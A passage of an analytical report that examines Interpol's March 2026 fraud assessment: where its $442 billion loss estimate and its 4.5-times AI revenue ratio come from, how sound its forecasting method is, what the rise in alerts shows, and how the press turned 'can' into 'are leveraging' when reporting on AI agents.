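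The case was also unusual for its time. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, which is mostly preparation for an attack. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, as the extortionist did. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail, so the percentages do not describe criminals in general. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

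Research from outside the AI companies was less alarming in March 2026. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels for signs of AI use and found little disruption. Criminals used AI mainly for work they had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts and manipulating search results, and in some romance scams. Beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of AI coding tools.

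This is good evidence that agents had not transformed everyday cybercrime, but it does not refute Interpol's claim. Hughes and colleagues studied the ordinary online underground and left out serious organized crime groups, which run many scam centres. A gang with a working agent also has little reason to discuss it on a forum.

The best argument for Interpol's general wording is probably that models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025. An agent that needed frequent direction then might need much less a year later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how, by September 2026, criminals who extorted companies over stolen data were leaving much of the break-in to AI, though people still set the targets and reviewed the data it stole. Interpol could not have known this in March, but its sentence about agents now describes hacking well. The sentence would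 have been accurate from the start if Interpol had written that an AI agent, under one person's direction, had done most of the technical work in a data extortion campaign.

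## Where the figures of $442 billion and 4.5 times come from

Interpol uses the extortion case as evidence of what AI agents can do, but it takes its figures for fraud losses and profits from other organizations. It puts global fraud losses "in 2025 alone" at $442 billion and says AI-enabled fraud is an estimated 4.5 times more profitable than other fraud. The first figure comes from an opinion survey and the second from records of cryptocurrency payments, and Interpol claims more than either source supports.

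### How a survey produced $442 billion

The estimate appears in the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams 2025 Report*. The alliance, a non-profit that brings together banks, technology companies, police and consumer groups, published the report with Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-prevention software. The polling firm Opinium surveyed 46,000 adults in 42 countries and territories with a 15-minute online questionnaire. Most national samples had 1,000 people, but the American one had 2,500 and the Irish one 500. Of the respondents, 23% had lost money to scams in the previous 12 months. Opinium asked how much they had lost in total, including anything they later got back.

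The alliance then scaled the answers up to the adult population, and it uses the United States to show how. Of the 2,500 Americans surveyed, 558, or 22.3%, had lost money. That share of 267 million adults is 59.6 million victims, and an average loss of $1,086.70 per victim gives an American total of $64.8 billion. The $442 billion covers all 42 markets.

In this calculation, each American respondent stands for about 107,000 adults, so one person who reports losing $50,000 adds more than $5 billion to the national total. In any survey of losses, a very large answer may be a mistake, a joke or the most serious fraud in the sample. Opinium discarded at least the top 2% of reported amounts, and up to 5% in countries with many extreme answers. This protects the estimate from invented losses, but it also removes some people who really did lose their savings, as victims of romance baiting often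 do.

### Which year, which countries and which victims

Opinium interviewed the American respondents between 26 February and 14 March 2025, and Cifas (2025), a British fraud-prevention organization, gives almost the same dates for the UK. The "last 12 months" in these countries therefore began around March 2024, and about ten of those months were in 2024, so Interpol's "in 2025 alone" is wrong. Interpol may have taken the year from the report's title. Its footnote links to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025), an announcement whose text gives neither the total nor the interview dates.

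The word "global" also needs qualifying, because the $442 billion total covers only the markets the alliance surveyed. The alliance explains this in its notes, though it writes "worldwide" in its main findings. The surveyed markets include China, India and the United States and are home to most of the world's people, but many countries are missing, including Russia, Bangladesh and Colombia. A year earlier, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) extrapolated to the whole world and put losses at $1.03 trillion, so the drop to $442 billion is not evidence that fraud declined.

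Opinium surveyed individuals, so the estimate excludes business losses. This is a large gap for Interpol, because business email compromise is the fraud its member countries report to it most often. But the survey does include a lot of petty crime. Shopping scams were the most common type, and anyone who paid for shoes that never arrived could count as a victim.

Online panels probably push the estimate up in poorer countries. Opinium balanced its samples by age, gender and region, but people who answer online questionnaires are likely to shop, bank and meet scammers online more than their neighbours do. The estimated losses in Nigeria come to 11.3% of economic output, which is hard to believe. The estimate may be so high partly because it treats people on an online panel as typical of all Nigerian adults.

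### What happened when the alliance asked more carefully

The Global Anti-Scam Alliance changed its method again in 2026. Its *Measuring What Matters* explains that victims may forget details or confuse promised profits with actual losses. Someone who paid $5,000 into a fake investment app that later displayed a balance of $40,000 might well report the larger sum. Interviewers now establish whether a person encountered a scam, then whether they responded, and only then whether they lost money. People who report larger losses have to confirm them. The alliance discards contradictory answers, along with any loss larger than the household's annual income unless the person can explain it.

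The share of people who had lost money to scams fell to 9% in the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2026). Some of that fall could be real, but the New Zealand results suggest that the method caused most of it. The estimated loss there dropped from NZ$3 billion to NZ$503.5 million in a year, although the share of adults who had encountered a scam rose only from 82% to 83%. The new estimate is based on 90 survey answers, according to News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026).

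The New Zealand case shows how much such a number depends on how the question is asked. If every country's losses had shrunk as much as New Zealand's did, the $442 billion would become about $74 billion. They can't all have shrunk that much, because the alliance's new estimate for 13 Asian markets alone is $136.5 billion.

### Recorded losses and other estimates

Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI for 2024, a third more than the year before. The comparable survey figure is its US total of $64.8 billion, about four times as high and for roughly the same period, since the $442 billion is an estimate for 42 countries. The two US totals still differ in whom they cover, because the FBI also counts businesses.

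A gap of that size is not surprising, because only 11% of North Americans in the survey who had experienced a scam reported it to the police. Recorded losses are therefore a minimum, and researchers disagree about how much higher actual losses are. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) adjusts the same FBI data for under-reporting and estimates losses of $119 billion a year. In the alliance's own report, a contributor from the bank JPMorganChase cites an estimate of up to $158 billion from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The alliance's US figure is conservative compared with these estimates.

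Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimated that American adults lost $68 billion to scams in 2025. This is close to the alliance's $64.8 billion for the earlier period, but the match may be partly luck, because the two surveys differ widely on the number of victims. Gallup surveyed more than 5,100 adults and found that 6% had been scammed, losing about $4,500 each on average. The alliance found that 22% had lost money, at an average of about $1,100 each.

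Fraud probably costs people hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but the exact figure of $442 billion is much less certain. It also can't show whether fraud is rising, because the alliance has changed its method twice in two years. FBI complaints are a better measure of the trend, although they also rise when victims become more willing to report. Journalists have continued to use the estimate. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026) gave the wrong number in its headline and the correct one in its summary, and described the losses as last year's.

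### How Chainalysis compared scams with and without AI sellers

The figure of 4.5 comes from a January 2026 report on cryptocurrency scams by Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency. Jacqueline Burns Koven, its head of cyber threat intelligence, explained the comparison to a US Senate committee that month in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026).

A blockchain is a public ledger of cryptocurrency payments. It shows which addresses sent and received money, but not who owns them. Chainalysis works out which addresses belong to scams and which belong to the businesses that supply them. Some of these suppliers are Chinese sellers of AI tools, often found on Telegram, who offer face-swapping software, deepfake technology and language models. If a scam had visibly paid one of these sellers, Chainalysis put it in the AI group. It then compared that group with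 scams that had no such payments:

| What Chainalysis measured | Scams linked to AI sellers | Other scams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average number of payments received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

A few enormous scams can pull up an average, but they hardly affect the median, which describes the operation in the middle of the group. The median gap is also large, so the difference does not depend on a few very large operations. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* summarizes the results as 4.5 times the revenue at nine times the activity. The first ratio compares operations' total revenue and the second their payments per day, so dividing one by the other does not show whether AI-linked scams take smaller payments.

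The comparison group is a bigger problem. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis cannot see on a blockchain. Chainalysis therefore counts them under "other scams", along with anyone who uses a free chatbot. Every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used it, so this group probably contains a great many AI users. If AI does increase takings, this mixing would make its effect look smaller than it is.

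The groups may also change as Chainalysis identifies more addresses. When Burns Koven testified, the company had traced at least $14 billion in scam payments for 2025 and expected the total to pass $17 billion. Its past revisions have been large. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's year-old estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency payments in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion.

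### Revenue is not profit

Burns Koven describes the result as "4.5 times more revenue per scam", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reported it the same way. Interpol instead wrote "more profitable", which is wrong because the comparison counts the money that scams received without subtracting what they spent on wages, guards, bribes and laundering. The mistake probably did not start with Interpol, since PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* (2026) attributes the phrase "4.5 times more profitable" to Chainalysis's own blog post.

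In an example with invented costs, an operation without AI tools takes in the average $719,000 and spends $419,000, leaving a profit of $300,000. Another operation buys AI tools and takes in $3.2 million, but it also needs more workers and pays launderers a percentage of everything they move, so it spends $2.6 million and makes a profit of $600,000. The second operation has about 4.5 times the revenue but only twice the profit. It also keeps 19% of its revenue, compared with 42% for the first, so by that measure it is less profitable.

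The figure of 4.5 could also understate the difference in profit. If AI replaced most of the second gang's workers and its costs were $800,000, its profit would be $2.4 million, eight times the first gang's. Chainalysis's figures are consistent with either case, and the evidence on whether AI is cheaper than trafficked labour is mixed.

### Large gangs may simply buy more tools

Even if 4.5 is only a ratio of revenues, it does not measure how much AI increases a scammer's revenue. Established gangs with many victims have more money to spend on tools such as face-swapping programs, and more use for them, so they would dominate the group using AI even if the tools did nothing for them.

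Imagine 1,005 scams in which AI has no effect at all. The large ones take $5 million each and the small ones $200,000, whatever they buy. One in three large scams buys AI tools, but only about one in 28 small ones does:

| | Large scams | Small scams | Average takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought AI tools | 50 | 30 | $3.2 million |
| Did not buy them | 100 | 825 | $719,000 |

The averages in this invented example match the ones Chainalysis found, even though AI didn't increase anyone's earnings. The ratio alone therefore can't show whether AI tools help scammers earn more or whether scammers who already earn more are more likely to buy them.

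Chainalysis's other comparisons suggest that a good part of the gap exists because the scammers who buy AI tools were already richer. Burns Koven also reports that, in dollar terms, scams using phishing kits were 688 times more effective than regular scams, and those buying social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. The buyers were probably running large businesses already, since it is very hard to believe that a packaged set of fake websites multiplies a criminal's income by 688. Compared with these ratios, 4.5 is modest, and AI tools could even look like one of the less important purchases.

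Large scams are also easier to classify. An operation that receives and sends thousands of payments gives Chainalysis more chances to find one that went to an AI seller, while a small scam's only such payment could easily go unnoticed. Large scams might therefore be overrepresented in the AI group even if small ones bought the tools just as often.

Following the same operations over time would give a better answer. Blockchain payments are dated, so Chainalysis could in principle compare a scam's takings before and after its first purchase from an AI seller, then compare the change with that of similar scams that bought nothing from AI sellers. Burns Koven's testimony includes no such comparison. She infers from the higher number of payments that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once. This is plausible and fits what some insiders told Gressel and colleagues, but a gang with more staff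 would also be expected to receive more payments.

Investment Executive reports another Chainalysis finding, that the average scam payment rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. Chainalysis links the rise partly to AI, but the average covers all the scams it tracks, and criminals may have chosen wealthier victims or promoted different frauds that year.

### What the ratio supports

The comparison shows that scams with visible links to AI sellers take in more money and receive more payments than other known crypto scams. Police who find a payment to one of these sellers therefore have reason to suspect a large operation and to look for more victims. The payments also show that successful criminals buy AI tools, which they would be unlikely to keep doing if the tools were worthless.

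Interpol applies the ratio to AI-enabled financial fraud in general and gives it as the reason to expect such fraud to grow. But Chainalysis studied only scams paid in cryptocurrency. In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's survey, 11% of those who had lost money had paid in cryptocurrency and 29% by bank transfer. A criminal who uses AI to redirect a company's supplier payments, or to pose as somebody's grandson on the phone, may do better or worse than these crypto scammers.

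Chainalysis did not single out AI agents either. It classified scams by whom they had paid, and the sellers mostly offered tools for changing a face, faking a video or writing a message. A scam belongs in the AI group if the gang used cryptocurrency to buy face-changing software from a seller Chainalysis knows, even if a trafficked worker uses the software only on video calls and decides everything else alone.

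## What Interpol forecast in March 2026, and why

Interpol gives the ratio of 4.5 as a reason to expect more AI-enabled fraud, but it based its main forecast on its member countries' answers about how they expected fraud to develop over the next three to five years. From those answers, it rated the overall global risk as high and projected "a significant escalation" in fraud.

Interpol's analysts themselves considered AI-enabled fraud "very likely to further expand and escalate". They thought schemes combining sextortion with another fraud, such as a fake investment, were almost certain to intensify in the near future. Intelligence agencies often attach numbers to such phrases, and in the United States "very likely" means a probability of 80% to 95%. Interpol does not define its phrases or say how much it expects fraud to grow, so an increase of either 30% or 300% by 2031 would fit its forecast.

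### How Interpol surveyed its member countries

Each country chose one of six answers: fraud would no longer exist, diminish significantly, diminish slightly, stabilize, increase or increase significantly. It also rated the harm it expected to the economy, society, health, governance and security, on a scale from none to severe. Interpol combined the answers using "a weighted analytical methodology".

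Weighting means counting some answers more than others, which can make sense when India's answer covers more than 1.4 billion people and Monaco's about 40,000. Interpol does not give the weights or say how many of its 196 members replied, which officials answered or how far the countries disagreed, so nobody outside the organization can recalculate the result.

The results for the five regions allow a partial check. The last column of the table shows the rise from 2024 to 2025 in fraud-related Notices and Diffusions, the alerts and requests that police circulate through Interpol.

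| Region | Expected course of fraud | Areas at high risk, out of five | Expected harm to security | Overall risk | Rise in alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Significant escalation | 4 | Moderate | High | 60% |
| Europe | Escalation | 5 | Major | High | 69% |
| Asia and the Pacific | Increase | 2 | Moderate | Moderate | 47% |
| Americas and the Caribbean | Increase | 2 | Minor | Moderate | 40% |
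| Middle East and North Africa | Stabilization | 1 | Minor | Moderate | 17% |
| World | Significant escalation | 3 | Major | High | 54% |

Interpol gives three of the five regions a moderate overall rating and reports a "significant" escalation only for Africa. Yet it rates the world as a whole as high, with a significant escalation. This may be correct, since a large share of Interpol's members are in Africa and Europe.

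In every row, though, the overall rating is high if at least three of the five areas are high, and moderate otherwise. Interpol does not state such a rule, and the pattern may be a coincidence. If Interpol does use this rule, the global rating meets the minimum for high, with three areas at high risk (the economy, society and security).

Interpol's rating for security is doubtful. Interpol expects major harm to security worldwide, but Europe is the only region where countries expected major harm. Two regions expected moderate harm and two expected minor harm, so a plain average would be moderate. Perhaps Interpol's weighting favours European countries, or countries with a lot of fraud. If the security rating had been moderate, the headline global risk might have been moderate too.

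The ratings do not always match the expected growth in fraud. Countries in the Middle East and North Africa expected fraud to stabilize but rated the economic risk as high because they expected major harm. Countries in the Americas already regarded fraud as a high threat and expected more of it, but their overall rating for the coming years was only moderate.

Police in the regions where alerts rose most also made the gloomiest forecasts. They may be right that fraud is growing faster. They may also be projecting their recent workload into the future, in which case their forecasts are little evidence of what AI will change.

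Police were already predicting growth in cybercrime before generative AI was widely available. In October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Interpol (2022) reported that more than 70% of the police who answered a survey expected crimes such as ransomware and phishing to increase within three to five years. According to the 2026 assessment, losses reported to the FBI more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, an average rise of more than 40% a year. In Singapore, however, losses fell in 2025. Overall, the forecast that fraud will grow is reasonable even without considering AI.

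### Where AI enters the forecast

In the key findings, Interpol says it expects fraud to escalate "mainly due to increased availability of AI technology and low barriers to entry", but it does not mention AI in the chapter on projections. By Interpol's description, its survey covered what countries expected to happen and how much harm would result, but not why. This explanation for the rise therefore probably came from Interpol's own analysts.

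Interpreting survey answers is a legitimate part of an analyst's job, but someone who read only the key findings would probably assume that the member countries had blamed AI. Some may well have done so in the other material they sent to Interpol. Interpol describes criminals using deepfakes and automated phishing tools in Africa, and faking the voices of company executives on live calls in Asia and the Pacific.

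Europe fits the explanation less well. It had the largest rise in alerts, and its members rated the risk as high in all five areas, yet Interpol's section on Europe does not mention AI. The section covers fake investment platforms, malware, money mules, QR codes and callers posing as relatives in trouble. Interpol reports AI-made images in sextortion cases from every region, so European police have certainly encountered AI-enabled fraud, but they don't seem to have made it central to what they told Interpol about fraud in general.

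Low barriers to entry are only partly due to AI. Interpol says in its introduction that generative AI has lowered them, but in its profile of offenders it says that fraud costs little to start, which attracts people from a wide range of economic backgrounds. Some frauds were already cheap to start before generative AI, such as letters promising an inheritance in return for a fee.

### What Interpol wrote about agents and industrialization

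Interpol's paragraph on agents is a single sentence in the chapter on technology. Its heading, about criminal use of agentic AI, implies that criminals are using agents, but the sentence, which begins with "Today", describes only what agents "can" do. Interpol supports this claim with the extortion case. It does not estimate how many criminals use agents or predict when more will, and its forecast does not depend on criminals adopting agents soon. Its forecast about technology covers AI-enabled fraud as a whole, most of which involves no agent.

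In its assessment, Interpol says that AI is "accelerating the industrialization of fraud" and that investment fraud in Africa has moved to an "industrialized" model, but it never uses the phrase "industrial scale". Secretary General Valdecy Urquiza also spoke of industrialization in the launch statement. The magazine The European quoted him correctly but used "industrial-scale" in its headline, *Global fraud summit told AI scams and sextortion are driving industrial-scale crime*.

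"Industrial scale" describes how much fraud there is, whereas "industrialization" describes how criminals organize it. A workshop becomes a factory when it divides up the work, buys standard parts and lowers the cost of each item. Fraud gangs had been doing much the same for years, using specialist recruiters and launderers and renting phishing kits. Interpol claims that AI speeds this up, not that agents started it, and Urquiza also named causes other than AI.

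Interpol's press release gives agents more prominence than the assessment does. It includes them in the first finding it lists, together with the claim that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times more profitable, and drops the word "estimated" from that claim. When Urquiza opened the Global Fraud Summit in Vienna on the same day, he talked about fabricated videos and synthetic voices that imitate relatives, managers and colleagues but did not mention agents, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026).

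### The argument from AI to more fraud

Interpol never sets out its argument in one place. Put together from the key findings and the chapter on technology, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI does work that people used to do, so each attempt at fraud costs less.
2. AI makes each contact more convincing, so more attempts succeed.
3. People with little money or skill can therefore commit fraud.
4. Criminal marketplaces sell the tools ready-made, so newcomers don't have to build them.
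5. AI-enabled fraud brings higher returns than other fraud.
6. Criminals therefore use AI more, and fraud grows significantly.

How much labour AI saves depends on the kind of fraud. Hughes and colleagues point out that many petty online schemes earn so little per attempt that they were only ever profitable with automation. Language models change far less there than they could in romance baiting, where most of the work is conversation. Gressel and colleagues found gangs using AI to write endless variations of the "wrong number" text that often opens such a scam, but had no reports of AI taking over the whole trust-building stage.

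Even when AI does save labour, a gang will defraud more people only if a shortage of labour was limiting it. It could instead defraud the same number with fewer workers, as Jetton imagined when he predicted fewer "worker bees".

The experiments are good evidence that AI makes fraudulent messages more convincing, or at least as convincing as a person's at a much lower cost. Interpol's introduction also claims, without giving a source, that the technology has made traditional detection methods and prevention messages "largely ineffective". But in the experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues, the strongest warning more than halved the share of people who gave their automated caller sensitive information. Those people were playing a role, but a difference that large is hard to reconcile with the claim that warnings hardly work.

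It is less clear that AI is bringing beginners into fraud. Language models certainly help people who write badly in the victim's language. But Interpol's data suggest that fraudsters are "highly-organized, skilled and adaptable", which does not sound like beginners. This may be because police bring mostly serious cases to Interpol. Or skilled criminals may build the tools and beginners use them. But on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, beginners still got more out of ready-made scripts than out of AI.

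The trade in tools is the best-documented part of the argument. Chainalysis has traced payments to sellers of AI tools, and Anthropic found a chat service built for romance scammers. Interpol also reports kits containing AI-made video avatars, cloned voices and biometric data. None of the products Interpol lists is an agent, but a criminal doesn't need to buy an agent from other criminals. The hacker in the extortion case used an ordinary commercial product.

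The claim of higher returns relies on the figure of 4.5, which compares revenues rather than profits and doesn't show that AI caused the difference. Low barriers to entry also make high returns hard to sustain, because newcomers join a profitable business until it is less profitable. Hughes and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who mass-produce web pages for advertising income, many of whom had complained since 2024 of falling revenues. These people were competing for clicks and search rankings, so the comparison with fraud is loose. But fraudsters also compete for a limited number of people who will answer a stranger, and someone who gets five "wrong number" texts a week will probably stop replying.

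The last step treats two predictions as one: that AI-enabled fraud will expand, and that AI will significantly increase the total amount of fraud. Interpol's "very likely" is safe for the first, because a scammer who translates one message with a chatbot is already committing AI-enabled fraud. If every scammer used AI as routinely as the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed, AI-enabled fraud would grow a great deal even if the number of victims stayed the same. The second prediction is much harder to support, and whether it comes true depends partly on what else limits the gangs.

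### An illustrative calculation

Moving the money is one such limit. This example uses invented figures only to show how cheaper conversations and a shortage of bank accounts interact.

Suppose a gang has to hold 100 conversations to find one person who pays. Each conversation costs $4 with a human worker and 40 cents with an AI agent. The victim sends $2,000 to a money mule's account. Banks stop or recover a quarter of the money on average, and the mules and launderers keep 40% of the rest.

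| Per paying victim | Human worker | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Victim sends | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Banks stop or recover | $500 | $500 |
| Mules and launderers keep | $600 | $600 |
| Conversations cost | $400 | $40 |
| Gang's profit | $500 | $860 |

The agent cuts the cost of conversation by 90%, but the profit per victim rises by only 72%, because most of the money from each victim was not spent on conversation. The gang should gain more from defrauding more people. If it spends $32,000 a month on conversations, it can defraud 80 people with human workers and 800 with agents. Its monthly profit would rise from $40,000 to $688,000, or about 17 times as much.

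But the gang also needs accounts to receive the payments. If it controls 50 mule accounts a month and the bank closes each one after two payments, it can collect from only 100 victims, however many the agents persuade. Its profit is then $86,000, slightly more than double what it made with human workers. To collect from all 800 victims, it would need 400 accounts, and mules and launderers would probably charge more if every gang wanted eight times as many.

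In this example, a shortage of workers limited the gang slightly, and a lack of accounts would soon limit it much more. A real gang with spare accounts and too few workers would gain far more from agents, while one already short of accounts would save only on wages.

The shortage of mules' bank accounts isn't a fixed limit on fraud. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) notes that criminals recruit many unwitting mules through job offers, romance scams and other social engineering. An AI agent that can talk someone into a fake investment might also be able to talk someone into lending a bank account. Interpol reports that fraudsters in the Middle East and North Africa coerce their own victims into acting as mules, and that in Europe they use mules in the victim's country because a domestic transfer looks less suspicious. When victims pay in cryptocurrency, the gang doesn't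 need a bank account to receive the money, though it may still need one to turn the money into cash.

Banks and police can also limit fraud, especially when payments are large. In July 2024 a company in Singapore sent $42.3 million to a fake supplier's account in Timor-Leste. Authorities in the two countries used Interpol's stop-payment mechanism, I-GRIP, to intercept $39 million, and later recovered another $2 million. Cheaper conversations with victims would not have helped the thieves keep that money. A $2,000 theft is much less likely to prompt such an international effort, and fast payments often leave banks little time to act.

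Defenders can use agents too. In scambaiting, someone poses as a victim to waste a fraudster's time or gather information. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* describes AI agents that do this automatically, and an arms race in which scammers use their own agents to screen out the fake victims.

Automated scambaiting might hurt gangs that rely on people much more than gangs that rely on agents, unless it also yielded information that helped the police find the gangs or close their accounts. If half the people answering the gang in the example were fake, it would need 200 conversations for each paying victim. Its profit per victim would then fall from $500 to $100 with human workers, but only from $860 to $820 with agents.

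### The 54% rise in alerts

The 54% rise in fraud-related Notices and Diffusions between 2024 and 2025 comes from Interpol's own records, while the figures for losses and profits came from other sources. A Notice goes to every member country, while a Diffusion goes only to the countries the sender chooses, according to Interpol's *International Notices system* (2025). Police use these alerts to seek someone's arrest, ask for information about a suspect or describe a criminal method, among other things.

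Interpol uses the increase as evidence for two different claims. In the key findings and press release, the rise shows that police are working together more effectively. In the body of the assessment, it highlights "the global scale of the crisis". According to the United Nations transcript, Urquiza used it the second way in Vienna, telling delegates that the threat was "accelerating" before giving the figure.

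Both claims may be true, but the figure can't show how much of the rise belongs to each. Police would send more alerts if fraud increased, but also if fraud stayed the same and more detectives learned to use the system. Interpol also requires an arrest warrant or court order before it publishes a Red Notice, so an alert from 2025 may concern a fraud committed several years earlier, quite possibly without any AI.

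Interpol does not say whether alerts about other crimes rose at the same rate, and it gives no absolute numbers for fraud. Red Notice Monitor's *increasing number of interpol red notices issued*, an article on a site run by lawyers who work on such cases, reports 15,548 Red Notices for all crimes in 2024, the highest annual total on record. If police are using the system more for every kind of crime, part of the 54% rise is not specific to fraud.

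Interpol also introduced a new alert in January 2025, the Silver Notice, which asks other countries to help trace criminal assets. Some Silver Notices concern fraud, and the 2024 figures include nothing equivalent. Their effect on the comparison with 2024 is probably small, because Interpol's *Silver Notice* reports just over 200 active requests across all crimes.

Another possible problem is how Interpol counted the alerts. According to a footnote in the assessment, it included all "valid" alerts published in either year under its codes for financial and commercial fraud. If "valid" means still in force at the time of the count, the comparison exaggerates the rise, because the older alerts had more time to lose that status. Interpol's *Compliance and review* explains that a task force keeps checking existing alerts and cancels those that break the rules.

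As an invented example, suppose police issued 1,000 fraud alerts in 2024 and 1,300 in 2025, a rise of 30%. If 200 of the 2024 alerts and 68 of the 2025 alerts had since lapsed, counting only those still in force would give 800 and 1,232, a rise of 54%. The real distortion may be much smaller, and there would be none if "valid" only means that an alert passed its first legal check.

Interpol is also inconsistent about who sent the alerts. Its key findings say that European countries issued "the majority", but the body of the report puts their share at 38%, followed by Asia and the Pacific with 28%. Interpol might have meant that Europe accounted for most of the increase, but a region that issued 38% of the alerts, and whose alerts rose by 69%, would account for a little under half of it.

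More fundamentally, alerts may miss the kind of fraud that agents make cheaper. Interpol says it supported more than 1,500 fraud cases in 2024 and 2025, involving $1.1 billion in lost assets, or roughly $730,000 per case. Police forces bring it large cases because tracing suspects and money across borders takes a lot of work. If a gang used agents to take $200 each from thousands of people in dozens of countries, many victims would never report it, and the police in each country might see only a few small losses that did not justify an international alert.

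## How the press and security analysts reacted in March and April 2026

Interpol's assessment did not estimate how often criminals used AI agents, and its records could not show this. Reporters covering the launch on 16 March 2026 had to tell readers whether agents were already running frauds or might do so one day. They had little information beyond a sentence or two in the assessment and another in the press release. Some wrote that scammers were already using agents, others that agents were capable of fraud, and others that few criminals had adopted them.

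### How "can" became "are leveraging"

In the press release, Interpol wrote that agents "can autonomously plan and execute complete fraud campaigns", "from reconnaissance to ransom demands". Zawya's *Financial frauds cost global economy over 442bln in 2025* repeated the sentence unchanged. The Press Trust of India, a news agency, quoted nearly the same words on 16 March, but introduced them by saying that scammers "are leveraging" the technology. ThePrint's *Financial frauds cost global economy over USD 442 bn in 2025* (2026) and Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026) both ran the agency's text, including the words "are leveraging".

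The mistake is understandable because police don't often warn about a technology that nobody is misusing, and a reporter in a hurry could read "can" as "do". Interpol's own heading, about criminal use of agentic AI, makes that reading more likely.

The agency also wrote that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable "as agentic AI systems are now capable" of running whole campaigns. If "as" means "because", the agency attributed the higher profits to agents, but Chainalysis calculated the ratio from payments to sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software. Interpol made both claims in one bullet point of its press release but did not say that one explains the other.

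In the version ThePrint published, the next sentence starts with stolen credentials and tailored ransom notes, which Interpol lists among the things agents can produce. It ends with fraudsters in Asia and the Pacific who faked executives' voices on live phone calls. Police reported those calls as actual frauds. Interpol did not attribute them to agents, though a reader could easily think it had.

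Lore Apostol went further on 17 March in TechNadu's *INTERPOL Warns of Escalating Global Financial Fraud Threat*, writing that criminals "deploy" agents to carry out entire campaigns. Apostol added that these capabilities helped criminals add sextortion to romance and investment scams. Interpol's press release lists sextortion as a separate finding, which mentions scripts and AI-generated content but not agents.

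The phrase "from reconnaissance to ransom demands" suggests that many of these writers worked from the press release. The Irish Examiner's *Interpol*, an article on the expected rise in fraud, evidently drew on the assessment itself, because it lists the stages in between, such as gathering credentials and selecting the most valuable data. It also kept the word "can". But even a careful reader of the assessment would have had to follow the footnote to Anthropic's report to learn that a person had directed the agent in Interpol's example.

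### TechRadar's doubts about adoption

Sead Fadilpašić was more sceptical in TechRadar's *Cybercriminals using AI for fraud are making far more profit, Interpol claims*. Fadilpašić wrote that agents sounded promising for criminals but had "not yet reached the level of mass-use" of generative AI, and that it remained to be seen whether they would. The only reason the article gives is that agents had not yet fulfilled their promise in legal uses either.

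TechRadar cites The Register, a British technology news site, as its source, so the doubt may have started there. Briefly's *AI-driven fraud far more profitable, Interpol warns* quotes passages from The Register's article about the profit figure, cloned voices and deepfake kits, but none about agents.

SC Media then repeated the comment in *Interpol*, a short news item based on TechRadar's article. The item reports that Interpol discussed "the potential of agentic AI", then describes agents as "not yet widely adopted by criminals" and "a future threat". Because the two sentences run together, the judgement about adoption looks like Interpol's. Interpol made no such judgement, and its sentence about agents begins with "Today".

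The agency and TechRadar could both have been right. One hacker had used an agent for most of a data extortion campaign, and others may have done the same, but most fraudsters had not. TechRadar's account was probably the better guide to ordinary fraud in March 2026. Hughes and colleagues had found little disruption on criminal forums, and none of the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed had described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Fadilpašić did not cite either study.

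### What happened to the figures

Interpol was more careful about the $442 billion estimate of global fraud losses than most of the coverage suggested. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* quotes Interpol as saying that losses are hard to estimate, partly because of under-reporting, and attributing the total to "one estimate". The Press Trust of India left out these caveats and reported that more than $442 billion had been "siphoned off" in 2025.

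Nick Holland's newsletter This Week in Fraud (2026) called the number "a realized loss figure for last year" on 31 March. It is an extrapolation from a survey that, in the United States and Britain, mostly covered 2024. Holland also compared the total with the $439 million that had been recovered, which he put at "well under" a tenth of one percent. The share is almost exactly a tenth of one percent, but the comparison is poor anyway because the total is an estimate of what individuals lost, whether or not they reported it.

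The Irish Examiner reported in a headline that fraud was up by 70%. This probably refers to the 69% rise in fraud-related alerts from European countries. If so, the newspaper presented an increase in police messages as an increase in crime.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East ran the most misleading headline, *Global Financial Fraud Reaches $442B, Driven by Autonomous AI Scams*. The article says only that agents "can" run scam campaigns. Agents can't have driven much of the total, because the American interviews behind it ended three months before Anthropic identified the extortion case, Interpol's only example of an agent.

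### Where "industrial scale" came from

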